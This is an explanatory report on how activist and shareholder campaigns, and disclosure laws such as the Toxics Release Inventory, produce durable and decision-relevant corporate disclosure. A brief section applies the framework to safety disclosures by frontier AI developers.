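# When Activist Pressure Produces Lasting Corporate Disclosure, and What It Predicts for Frontier AI Developers

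## Corporate disclosure, activist campaigns and two tests of success

Corporate disclosure is information that companies publish or file with an authority about their conduct or products. Annual accounts are the most familiar example. For decades, campaigners have also pressed companies to disclose information they would rather keep private, such as what a factory emits or whom a bank lends to. More recently, campaigners have pressed the developers of the most capable AI systems to disclose how they test those systems for danger.

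Some of these disclosures last, while others lapse. A 1975 US law requires most mortgage lenders to report on their lending, and the FFIEC (2026), a council of US bank regulators, published the 2025 records of 4,782 institutions. HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025) recounts that Google, Facebook and Twitter began publishing figures on the make-up of their workforces in 2014, after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called on the industry to diversify. Google and Microsoft skipped their diversity reports in 2025, as political attacks on diversity programmes mounted.

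### Who presses, and what counts as voluntary

Activist pressure can come from campaign groups, shareholders, employees, customers and rating projects. A US investor can file a shareholder proposal, a resolution that goes to a vote at the company's annual meeting and is usually only advisory. Campaign groups can be shareholders too. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals held stock in more than 80 companies in 2010 and used it to file proposals, according to *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015). Employees can press from inside, and customers can take their money elsewhere or threaten to. Rating projects send every company the same questions and publish the answers. CDP, a London nonprofit, does this each year for climate change, and in 2016 it got at least some climate information from 67% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

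Voluntary disclosure is disclosure that no law requires. A company that publishes a report to end a boycott has disclosed voluntarily, even if its managers felt they had no choice. Mandatory disclosure is required by a statute or a regulator. The distinction is less clear where the law leaves the judgement to the company. US securities law requires listed companies to report material risks, meaning those important to investors. But Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) point out in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks* that some companies do not regard climate risk as material. Those companies choose what to tell investors about it.

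Lawmakers like disclosure rules because they cost less and are less prescriptive than direct controls on conduct (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). A rule does not make disclosure permanent, though. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, proposed to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Two months later the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to scrap a workforce report that dates from 1966 (Olson, 2026, *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting*).

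### Durable and decision-relevant

A disclosure is durable if the company still publishes it, in comparable form, after the campaign has ended and after a change of management or political climate. A reader can check this by comparing the edition from the year the campaigners won with the latest one. The disclosure passes if both editions report the figures the campaigners asked for, under the same definitions, and either the company's chief executive or the country's government has changed in between. If neither has changed yet, it is too early to tell.

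The condition about comparable form matters more than it may seem. Microsoft told HR Brew that it had moved on from a traditional diversity report to "stories, videos, and insights that show inclusion in action". The company still publishes something, but readers can't compare a video with the previous year's percentages.

A disclosure is decision-relevant if it is specific, comparable and timely enough that an identifiable user acts differently because of it. Showing this requires naming the user, the decision and the item of information that changed it. A pension fund that votes against a director because of one figure in a report qualifies as a user, but "stakeholders" is too vague. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives the example of the 2010 US law that puts calorie counts on menus, so that diners can read the number before ordering and choose something else. Much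 disclosure fails this test. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the consumers, investors, workers and residents who might have used it.

Decision-relevance concerns what the user of a disclosure does. Whether the company then behaves better is a separate and doubtful question. In a lecture that ECGI's *What to expect from sustainability disclosures* (2025) reviews, Christian Leuz of the University of Chicago concluded that disclosure mandates have value but do not always work and cannot change corporate conduct by themselves.

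A disclosure can pass either test and fail the other, so there are four cases to keep apart.

The mortgage data are both durable and decision-relevant. Bank examiners use them to look for signs of discrimination, and the industry uses them too. On an ABA Banking Journal podcast (2026), an economist at the American Bankers Association used the 2025 figures to see where banks face the strongest competition from other lenders.

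Disclosure can be durable without being decision-relevant. US water suppliers, including private companies, have sent customers a yearly report on contaminants since the late 1990s. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* criticises the report's design for lacking comparable measures. A household can read the report every year without learning whether its water is better than the next town's.

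*Decision-relevant, but not durable.* After 2020, investors campaigned for companies to publish their EEO-1 form, the workforce report that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has now voted to abolish. The form made companies easy to compare because every employer filled in the same boxes for job category, sex and race. Publication rose strongly and then fell sharply (Society for Corporate Governance, 2026). The investors who asked for the form are its identifiable users, but it is much less clear how many changed a vote or a holding because of it, so this example counts as decision-relevant more for the quality of its information than for proven use.

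Commitments to consider diverse board candidates met neither test. Many companies once stated in the documents they send to shareholders before the annual meeting that they would include women and people of colour among the candidates for the board. These statements of intent did not show who got an interview. They also did not last. According to the Society for Corporate Governance, the share of S&P 500 companies with such a commitment fell from 40.6% in 2024 to 12.1% in filings up to early March 2026.

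Two common failures are box-ticking, which meets the letter of a demand but gives users nothing to act on, and selective disclosure, in which companies publish only the flattering or harmless part of the record. Morrison (2026), in *Data Signal Selective Workforce Disclosure*, describes a recent case of selective disclosure. In 2026 companies kept publishing operational workforce figures at roughly the old rate, but the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing the sex of their leaders fell to 62.2%, from 86.0% two years earlier.

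### Why the evidence is hard to read

A campaign group's success rate can overstate how many of the remaining companies would give in to pressure, because the group may have started with those most likely to do so. Suppose an industry has 100 companies, 30 of which would give in, and a group that is good at guessing which ones approaches 20. If 16 of them publish what it wants, its success rate is 80%. Only 14 of the remaining 80 companies would give in, a rate of 17.5%.

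Campaigners have every reason to choose in this way. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, set out the logic in a formal model. The activist makes a demand, promises a reward (praise, say, or a seal of approval) if the company meets it, and threatens some harm if the company refuses. Write x₀ for the company's present practices, x_D for the practices demanded, π for profit, r for the reward and h for the harm. A company that does the sums concedes when

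π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

Some companies refuse activists' demands on principle, regardless of the reward or harm they face. Let p be the probability that a given company is open to pressure. If the company refuses on principle, the activist bears the cost of delivering the harm and wins nothing, so the expected gain from a campaign rises steeply with p. In the paper's worked example, if reward and harm cost the activist the same to deliver, the gain is proportional to p/(1 − p). The expected gain is therefore sixteen times as large for a company with an 80% chance of being open to pressure as for one with a 20% chance.

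Real campaigners seem to reason like this. When the Rainforest Action Network, a US environmental group, wanted to press a carmaker on climate change, it picked Ford, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more. Ford had one prominent brand to attack and a chairman known to sympathise with environmental causes.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how general the pattern is. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, argue that campaigners target both the most receptive companies and the most resistant, because a stubborn company makes a good villain and helps to rally supporters. On this view, which they tested on 300 large firms over fifteen years, campaigners leave the companies in the middle alone. If they are right, the success rate among targets is an average over two unusual groups, and it is hard to say whether it overstates or understates how well campaigns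 would work on other companies.

Earlier campaigns also make it harder to tell what a later one achieved. McDonnell and colleagues (2015) followed 300 large US firms from 1993 to 2009 and found that those activists targeted often were more likely to start a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on social responsibility, and that these steps then made the firms more receptive to later demands. Nike resisted accusations about sweatshops for decades. It changed course after protests at more than 40 universities in the late 1990s, began a yearly responsibility report in 2001, and by 2015 ranked among the most accommodating companies in its industry. Someone who studied only a later campaign against Nike would credit it with the effects of the student protests.

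Some companies were going to publish anyway. Climate disclosure and environmental shareholder proposals both became more common between 2010 and 2016, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A company with a report nearly ready also loses nothing by presenting it as a concession to activists.

All this tends to make campaigns look more effective than they are. But companies sometimes give way before anyone has attacked them, and a researcher who counts them as untouched by the campaign will underrate it. In Baron and Diermeier's example, a company can head off a campaign by making less than half the change the activist would have demanded, provided it trusts the activist to stay away afterwards. Lowe's, a chain of home improvement stores, agreed to the Rainforest Action Network's demands on timber from old forests before the group had run any advertisements.

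Failed campaigns leave few records to study. Datasets rarely include a letter that a company ignored. The eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* all came into force, and researchers cannot apply the same analysis to disclosures that campaigners demanded but never got.

### What a good study does about it

The basic remedy is a comparison group. If 60 of 100 targeted companies start to publish, and 45 of 100 similar untargeted companies do so over the same years, the campaign accounts for about 15 of the 60, or somewhat more if some of the 45 published for fear of being targeted next. The two groups should also have followed similar trends before the campaign began, and the change should come after the demand. It also helps to study how activists choose targets alongside how companies respond, as *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley,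 2009) does for 552 environmental campaigns against US firms. The best evidence comes from a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to a company's own plans determines whether it comes under pressure.

Flammer and colleagues used all of these except the study of target choice. They studied 265 large US companies between 2010 and 2016. Every company had received at least one social or environmental shareholder proposal, so all of them faced a real prospect of more. For each year, the researchers counted how many of three kinds of climate risk (from regulation, from physical events such as floods, and from other causes) a company reported to CDP. They then compared each company with itself over time, after removing the general upward trend. One additional environmental proposal was associated with about 0.10 more kinds of risk reported the following year, an increase of about 4.6%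 on the average of 2.2.

That leaves open whether investors had picked companies that were about to disclose more anyway. To address this, they looked at "waves", in which one investor sends the same proposal to at least five companies in a season, largely regardless of how the companies differ. When they used only pressure from waves, the estimate rose to 0.35, or about 16%.

The wave estimate is higher than the simple one, though it should have been lower if easy targets had been inflating the simple estimate. Perhaps investors tend to target laggards. The rise may instead reflect who starts waves, since about nine in ten come from institutional investors such as pension funds, whose proposals seem to have more effect in any case. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6, which is too wide to settle the question. Waves are also not random, because an investor presumably picks a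 subject on which it expects to make progress, and may be writing privately to the same companies.

So shareholder pressure probably increases disclosure modestly. It is unclear whether the increase lasts, since the main estimate covers only one year ahead and the data stop in 2016. Share prices rose by about 1% over the 21 trading days around the release of the CDP reports, which suggests that investors were reading them and is a hint of decision-relevance. But Flammer and colleagues warn against a causal reading, because the companies that disclose may be the ones with good news.

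### What frontier AI developers publish

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Campaigners now make much the same demands of them as they once made of banks and chemical plants, and the developers respond mostly through three kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and what it does when a model has them. A system card, or model card, is a report released with a particular model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A training-data summary is a public description of the data used to train a model.

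Much of this disclosure was voluntary at first, though laws in California and the European Union now require parts of it. A hospital might use system cards to choose between two models, and a novelist might search a training-data summary for grounds to sue or to ask for a licence fee.

Comparable form is the harder condition to meet. Developers largely choose their own tests, with no equivalent of the EEO-1 form's standard categories. They also have legitimate reasons to change those tests, since a test that every new model passes is uninformative. A fair check of durability would therefore be whether a developer keeps answering the same question, such as whether its model could help a novice make a pathogen, even when it changes the test. There has been little time to check this, since the oldest safety frameworks date from 2023 and have been through only one change in political climate,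 when the US administration changed in January 2025.

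## How campaigns get companies to disclose

In the simplest economic theory, companies disclose without any campaign. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why. Suppose buyers know that any company could prove how good its product is. The company with the best product proves it to stand out. Buyers then infer that every silent company has something worse, so the company with the next best product has a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the company with the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling.

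### Why companies can afford to stay silent

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) pointed out that unravelling stops early when disclosure has downsides for the company. Compiling a report takes money, rivals may learn from it, and lawyers may quote it in court. The audience then can't tell whether a silent company has a terrible record or a middling one that wasn't worth publishing.

A small example shows what a campaign changes. Suppose the quality of companies' records runs evenly from 0 to 100, and each company benefits from whatever quality its audience believes it to have. Disclosing costs c, in the same units. A campaign makes silence cost s, through bad publicity, say, or awkward questions at the annual meeting. A company of quality q ends up with q − c if it discloses. If it stays silent, it gets the average quality of the silent companies, less s. When every company below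 some threshold t stays silent, that average is t/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2 − s, so t = 2(c − s)

If disclosure costs c = 40 and there is no campaign, the threshold is 80 and only the top 20% of companies disclose. If a campaign imposes a penalty of 25 on companies that stay silent, the threshold falls to 30 and 70% disclose.

The threshold falls by 50 points, twice the size of the pressure, because each company that discloses makes silence look worse for the others. When the campaign starts, the audience still assumes that silent companies average 40, so the threshold first drops only to 55. Companies between 55 and 80 then disclose, which lowers the average of the silent group to 27.5. The threshold therefore drops to 42.5, and the same process lowers it to about 36 and eventually to 30.

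The companies that disclose under pressure are therefore those with middling records. The worst 30%, presumably the companies campaigners most want to hear from, stay silent. More pressure would get some of them to disclose too, but the very worst stay silent until s reaches 40, the full cost of disclosing.

In the same formula, the threshold becomes 2c when the campaign ends and s returns to zero. The companies that began disclosing because of the campaign will all continue only if the cost of disclosing has by then fallen to 15 or less. That is plausible if the main cost was setting up the data collection, but much less so if it comes from what rivals and litigants learn from each new disclosure.

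The model makes two doubtful assumptions, that companies disclose truthfully and that the audience draws inferences from silence. If companies could lie without risk, a bad company would publish the same report as a good one and readers would learn nothing. If the audience assumes that silent companies have an average record of 50, the campaign lowers the disclosure threshold only to 65, so half of the companies that would have disclosed to a suspicious audience stay silent.

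Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, identified another reason for silence, which applies even when disclosure is free. The audience may not know whether the company has the information. Suppose half of all companies have measured their record and outsiders can't tell which half. On the same scale of 0 to 100, companies that have measured will disclose only scores above about 41. A company that scores 35 can keep quiet and pass for one that has never measured its record. If nine in ten have measured, the threshold falls to about 24.

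Flammer and colleagues note that some companies do not know their own exposure to climate change and would have to study it before they could report anything. This explains why campaigners often ask a company to carry out an assessment as well as publish it.

### From filing to vote

The shareholder proposal has been the cheapest way for US investors to put pressure on companies that don't disclose. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule governing these proposals, now called Rule 14a-8, in 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the SEC had concluded that a company's proxy materials, the documents it sends out before its annual meeting, would mislead shareholders if they left out proposals that managers knew were coming.

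An investor can submit a shareholder proposal after holding at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, or a larger amount for a shorter time. The proposal can run to 500 words and must reach the company about four months before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy mailing. The company can then print it in its proxy materials, negotiate with the investor, or try to exclude it. The company can exclude it only on one of thirteen grounds, for example that the proposal concerns ordinary business or that the company already does what the investor requests. It must also notify the SEC at least 80 days before filing its proxy materials.

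Until late 2025, companies used this notice to ask SEC staff for a "no-action" letter, in which the staff agreed not to recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. This gave companies and shareholders a free and fairly quick way to resolve disputes over exclusion. In the 2025 season, the staff turned down 89 of the 290 requests they answered.

Before shareholders vote on a proposal, the company may offer to publish all or part of the requested report if the investor withdraws it. Managers then avoid a public vote on a critic's proposal, and the investor avoids the risk of an embarrassing result. The company's promise is usually informal, so if it publishes one thin report and stops, the investor's main remedy is to file another proposal.

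Proposals that are neither excluded nor withdrawn go to a vote, and most lose. An earlier study by Flammer put average support for social and environmental proposals at 13.5%. Even a winning vote is usually advisory. But investors often file proposals they don't expect to win to get management's attention, and a strong vote is hard to ignore. ExxonMobil opposed a 2017 proposal asking it to report how climate change could hurt its business. The proposal won 63% support in May, and by December the company had agreed to publish this information.

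### How much proposals achieve

Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to Public and Private Politics*, studied whether S&P 500 companies disclosed climate information through CDP, a nonprofit that sends out a yearly questionnaire. Companies were more likely to disclose if they or others in their industry had received a shareholder resolution on the environment. Threats of state regulation had a similar effect, even when the regulation was aimed at other industries.

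The effect on other companies in the same industry matters because one proposal can increase the pressure to disclose on companies that never received one. It is also the finding most open to doubt, because these companies share customers, regulators and press coverage, any of which could prompt both the resolutions and the disclosure. The study measured only whether companies took part, not whether they published anything useful.

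Flammer and colleagues measured how much companies reported. Their main estimate is that companies reported roughly one additional kind of climate risk for every ten environmental proposals. The figure is small partly because many companies already reported all three kinds of risk that the researchers counted. The researchers also counted a vague answer the same as a detailed one.

The effect of a proposal seems to depend on who files it, though differences of this size between the groups could easily have arisen by chance. Proposals from institutional investors were followed by an increase of 0.12 in the number of kinds of risk disclosed, against 0.06 for proposals from individuals, unions and religious groups. Among institutions, the increase was 0.15 for long-term holders and about zero for short-term ones. Flammer and colleagues reasonably suggest that managers have less to fear from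 long-term holders, who are less likely to sell on bad news. In the model, such investors lower c and raise s.

McDonnell and colleagues, who found that repeatedly targeted companies become more receptive, suggest why. A company sets up a social responsibility report or board committee largely to defend itself, but both then make later demands harder to dismiss, which managers did not plan. Outsiders can check the report's claims, and the committee gives critics someone inside the company whose job is to answer them.

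An early campaign can make later disclosure easier, because the data systems, the staff and the habit of publishing already exist. The study covered many years, so the researchers could see the order of events. But activists chose their targets, so a company that was slowly becoming more open for other reasons might both attract activists and set up a committee.

### What the SEC changed in 2025 and 2026

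Nearly all of this evidence comes from years when SEC staff refereed the process. They have since stopped, and the agency has proposed abolishing the rule.

In February 2025, during the proxy season, SEC staff withdrew guidance that had favoured shareholders. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) also describes a change that month in how staff interpreted the ownership-reporting rules. The change raised doubts about whether large funds that engage with a company's management could keep using the shorter reporting form meant for passive investors, and many of these funds changed how they deal with companies.

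On 17 November 2025 the SEC staff stopped ruling on almost all exclusions, citing a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown. Instead, they sent a letter of no objection to companies that declared they had a "reasonable basis" for excluding a proposal. On 14 August 2026 they stopped sending those letters too, as Grannis, Mainoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEC Further Modifies Its Rule 14a-8 Response Process*.

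*Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) gives the fullest comparison of the proxy seasons before and after November 2025. It comes from Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises companies on excluding shareholder proposals.

| Proposals, as of 1 July | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 802 | 640 |
| Excluded | 201 (25%) | 166 (26%) |
| Withdrawn | 106 (13%) | 46 (7%) |
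| Voted on | 439 (55%) | 388 (61%) |
| Average support | 23.1% | 23.8% |
| Won a majority | 50 | 29 |

Companies sent the SEC 179 exclusion requests, down from 378 the year before, despite their new freedom to exclude proposals. Without a staff letter to rely on, they had to consider the risk of a lawsuit. Some investors did sue. One court ordered a company to include the proposal, two declined to intervene, and three cases settled. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* reports that companies disproportionately excluded new and revised proposals, which puts requests for new kinds of disclosure at a disadvantage.

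The bigger change was in what investors filed. Governance proposals, such as those for an independent board chair, rose from 225 to 302. Social and environmental proposals, which include most demands for disclosure, each fell by about 35%. Gibson Dunn counted 126 climate proposals in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 37 in 2026. Alliance Advisors (2026), which advises companies on shareholder votes, attributes the decline to waning interest among institutional investors and pressure from federal and state officials, and doubts that it will reverse. The staff's withdrawal may also have discouraged some investors from filing, but the timing makes its effect hard to separate from that of political pressure, and climate proposals had already fallen by more than a third before the withdrawal.

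The fall in withdrawals may be the most important figure in the table, since companies make promises at the withdrawal stage. It is also the least reliable, because some companies reached agreements in 2026 without formally withdrawing their exclusion requests, and the count may not include them.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule. Its main argument, in the fact sheet *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), is that the rule exceeds the agency's authority under the 1934 securities law. It also argues that a federal rule has held back state law and private arrangements between companies and their owners. Without the rule, state law and company bylaws would decide whether a shareholder proposal gets printed. No US state requires boards to print them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.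 The SEC had already proposed in June to withdraw its climate reporting rules.

A second amendment would affect proposals that an investor presents at the meeting but the company has not printed. Managers could vote on these proposals with the shares of everyone who had returned the company's voting form, unless the shareholder had ticked a box to prevent it. McRitchie (2026) writes in *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the change, that comments closed on 20 November and a final vote could come before the 2027 season. He reports that the SEC expects savings of about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, and that it puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. That is a small sum per proposal for a large listed company, so the case for abolition rests mainly on the legal argument and on the view that proposals distract from the meeting's business.

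Rescission would not reduce s to zero. Investors excluded in 2026 publicised the exclusions and campaigned against directors' re-election. But these methods cost more, and a small investor with a new demand can't easily use them.

### Political spending, a campaign that won without a law

Disclosure of political spending is a useful test case because campaigners won it through shareholder proposals, without a federal law requiring it, and kept campaigning through the changes at the SEC. US companies can give their own money to state-level political groups, trade associations and nonprofits that need not name their donors. Some recipients must report what they get, but no federal rule requires the company to publish a full list.

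The Center for Political Accountability, a Washington nonprofit, has worked with shareholders since 2003 to get companies to disclose their political spending. Its partners file a standard proposal that asks a company to publish its political spending and the policies that govern it, and to have the board oversee both. Since 2011 the center has also produced an index with the Zicklin Center at the Wharton business school. The index scores companies on what they make public, so a company that discloses nothing gets a low score where it might otherwise have escaped notice. Political spending also suits this kind of pressure because a company has records of what it gave, so it can't plausibly claim not to know, and it can easily copy a rival's disclosure page.

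Carroll, Pahlic and Freed (2026) report in *2026 Proxy Season* that 391 S&P 500 companies disclosed at least some of one type of political spending, or prohibited it, in 2025, up from 243 in 2015. The number with board oversight rose from 214 to 328. A company can count toward the 391 by listing its gifts to candidates and leaving out its payments to trade associations. A score of 90% or more on the CPA-Zicklin Index is a stricter measure. The number of S&P 500 companies that reach it rose from 89 in 2022 to 103 in 2024 and 112 in 2025, which is still under a quarter of the S&P 500 (Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, 2025, *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index Finds Strong Corporate Support for Robust Political Disclosure*).

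It is hard to tell how much of the rise the campaign caused. Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, who run the campaign, point out that in each edition roughly half or more of the most improved companies had recently heard from its shareholder partners. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the companies that did not improve had also heard from them. The next 489 largest companies, which the index also covers, are a rough comparison group. Morrison (2025), in *Benchmarking Corporate Political Spending Practices & Disclosure*, notes that they score far lower and barely changed between 2024 and 2025. This fits the idea that pressure matters, but smaller companies also attract less attention from journalists and customers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of proposals.

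Support for the proposal was unusually strong until recently. According to Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2025), 11 of the 14 environmental and social proposals that won more than 30% of the vote in 2025 were about political contributions, including five that won majorities. In 2026, Zepralka and colleagues had seen 14 proposals on the subject go to a vote, and none won a majority. Average support for the centre's own version fell from 41% to 31.7%. Carroll and colleagues call this stable compared with other social and environmental topics, which understates a nine-point drop.

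Yet companies kept making concessions. The centre's partners filed at 29 companies in 2026, and ten agreed to carry out some or all of the proposal. Six excluded it, one of which was sued and settled by agreeing to part of the demand. A seventh announced an exclusion, then reversed it and largely did what the proposal asked. It seems that a company can find agreeing less trouble than fighting, even when it would win the vote.

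Political-spending disclosure meets only part of this report's definition of durability. It survived the change of administration in January 2025, at least through that year's index, and the index allows comparison between years. But the campaign has never stopped, so nobody yet knows what these companies would publish if the proposals and the scoring ended.

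## When published information changes decisions

Campaigners press a company to publish its record because they expect somebody to use it. The best evidence on whether anyone does comes from disclosures that governments require. A disclosure law usually covers only some organisations and takes effect on a fixed date, so researchers get a comparison group that voluntary disclosure rarely provides.

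### From publication to response

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) set out the "action cycle" that *Full Disclosure* later relied on. A rule requires a company to publish new information. Users notice the information, work out what it means for them and change a choice, such as where to eat or which shares to hold. The company then notices the change in its customers' or investors' behavior, works out what it means for its own goals, and responds, ideally by improving whatever the information measured.

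Disclosure can change users' behaviour without serving the law's purpose. Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses. If shoppers use the labels to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels change what people buy but do little to reduce heart disease.

More often, published information does little to change decisions. Employers must label hazardous substances at work, but few workers can easily change jobs or working conditions, so the labels have had little effect. Most patients ignore hospital report cards and still ask their doctor, family and friends. According to Fung and colleagues, most American shoppers don't understand what "carbohydrate" or "calorie" means. Home buyers who want to know about nearby pollution won't find the figures in an estate agent's office.

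Even when users act, the company may not respond. A carmaker whose customers avoid a model that rolls over easily needs three or four years to design a new one. A cereal maker may blame a rival's advertising for falling sales of a sugary brand. Managers also tend to ignore reactions that don't affect their main goals. A primary school with a bad report card might improve if parents withdraw their children, but probably not if former pupils later fail to find work.

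These losses multiply. Suppose 40% of a company's customers notice a disclosure, half of those understand it, and a quarter of those buy elsewhere. The company loses 5% of its customers, which a restaurant would notice but a large hospital might attribute to chance.

But companies sometimes act before anyone has used the information. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public first saw their figures, and food companies launched healthier products well before labels became mandatory. Managers were guessing how customers or investors would react. Researchers can easily miss this effect, just as they can miss companies that give way before a campaign reaches them.

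### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people living nearby. The following August a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. American unions had already been demanding information about workplace hazards, and citizen groups had been demanding it about toxic risks. Some local governments had responded by passing "right-to-know" laws. In 1986 Congress passed a national law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act.

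Much of the act deals with preparing for accidents, but one section created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees had to report how much of each listed chemical they released in a year, if they handled more than a threshold amount of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to publish the figures, which started with 1987 and first became public in 1989.

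Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) examined how reporters and investors reacted to that first release. Newspapers and magazines were more likely to write about a company's pollution if its figures were higher. Companies that had reported lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the data came out. Nearly three quarters of the reported pollution came from companies with publicly traded shares, so investors could react to most of it.

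*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell furthest on the day the data were released later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industry. In this case, investors used the published information and companies responded to the investors' reaction.

Both findings have other possible explanations. All the companies' figures came out together, so any other bad news for polluting industries that day would have depressed the same shares. A company with an unusually bad first year would probably report a lower figure later, whatever its share price did. Still, the two findings fit together well and offer a plausible reason for managers to care about a figure that carried no penalty.

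The inventory's overall effect is much less certain. Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, and supporters credited disclosure. But nobody had kept a national record of toxic emissions before the inventory, so researchers can't tell whether releases were already falling. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, adding new controls on toxic air pollutants. When Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, asked whether disclosure had caused the reductions, most existing research was on share prices.

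There is less evidence that the law changed the decisions of residents, for whom Congress wrote it. Earlier research found that even large falls in reported releases raised house prices by at most about 0.5%, if at all. The economist Nicholas Sanders did find a response when the inventory grew. In 1998 the EPA told several heavily polluting industries to start reporting, and their data became public in 2000 (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland). Sanders inferred from the housing market that households then revised their beliefs about local pollution. Perhaps residents react when they learn something new from the figures, such as how much a nearby power station emits, and take little notice of yearly updates.

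The companies also produce the figures themselves, often by estimating instead of measuring. Fung and colleagues conclude that disclosure led manufacturers to reduce their overall releases, but that some made only "paper" changes to their estimating methods or definitions. Others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic.

The reporting threshold can exaggerate progress even if every company is honest, because it is based on how much of a chemical a plant uses. For many uses it is 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a plant cleans metal parts with 10,500 pounds of a solvent and 9,000 pounds of it evaporates. The plant reports 9,000 pounds. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, 8,500 evaporate, and it reports nothing. The public record shows a fall of 9,000 pounds when the real fall was 500. In the notes to its *2024 TRI Preliminary Dataset*, the EPA warns that facilities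 may leave out chemicals they handle in amounts below the threshold. In a total measured in pounds, a pound of ammonia also counts the same as a pound of something far more poisonous.

The programme has lasted. According to the EPA, 21,669 facilities reported releases of 3.3 billion pounds for 2023, 21% less than ten years earlier. The decline came before 2021, and Borst (2025) reported for E&E News that releases had risen by about 10% since then. Power stations account for more than half of the ten-year fall in air releases, mainly because they emitted less hydrochloric and sulphuric acid. Coal plant closures and pollution controls probably contributed more to that reduction than people reading the inventory did.

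The list of chemicals is still growing. A 2020 law requires the EPA to add new PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, every year. In February 2026 the agency added one more, bringing the number of PFAS listed to 206. The reporting threshold for the new chemical is only 100 pounds, and companies must submit their first reports on it by July 2027.

The tools that help people read such data look less secure. An EPA table of data releases lists TRI Explorer, which searches the inventory, as offline for maintenance, with no return date. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reports that the agency's estimates of that risk are missing this year, after communities had used them against polluters for decades. These estimates are more useful to residents than the number of pounds of benzene released. The administration has also paused a separate greenhouse-gas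 reporting programme.

### Putting a record in front of a reader

Some disclosures are much easier for readers to find than others. The inventory is in a database, whereas water suppliers send customers a yearly report on contaminants. The 1996 law that requires this report also requires it to list any violations of drinking-water rules, and larger utilities had to mail it directly to customers.

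Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003, a period that included years before and after the change. They estimated that the larger utilities, which had to mail the reports, cut total violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project, run by Fung, Graham and Weil, puts the reduction in severe health violations at 40% to 57%.

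These are large effects for a leaflet that many households presumably throw away, especially since a household can't normally switch to another water company. The most likely explanation is that managers didn't want to mail every customer news of a violation, so they fixed problems in advance. They also answer to local politicians, who get the same leaflet. If so, the notices changed what suppliers did without any identifiable customer acting on them.

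The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), who later studied violations nationwide, point out that the earlier estimate comes from a single state. A supplier can also avoid violations without cleaning its water. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts water systems over much the same years, concerns the federal rule on coliform bacteria, whose presence suggests that germs may be getting in. Under that rule, a system that took at least 40 samples a month broke the limit if more than 5% of them tested positive. Three positives out of 40 is 7.5%, a violation. If the supplier takes 20 more samples and all come back clean, the rate falls to 5% and the violation disappears.

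The study found that the systems with the most to gain from extra samples were the most likely to take them, and that there would have been significantly more violations without the extra samples. Extra sampling would inflate the estimated effect of the mailed reports only if large suppliers did more of it after the reports began, but they had a motive to do so.

Mine safety provides a cleaner test of whether it matters where information appears. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up those records elsewhere, so any effect of the rule must come from putting them where investors would see them.

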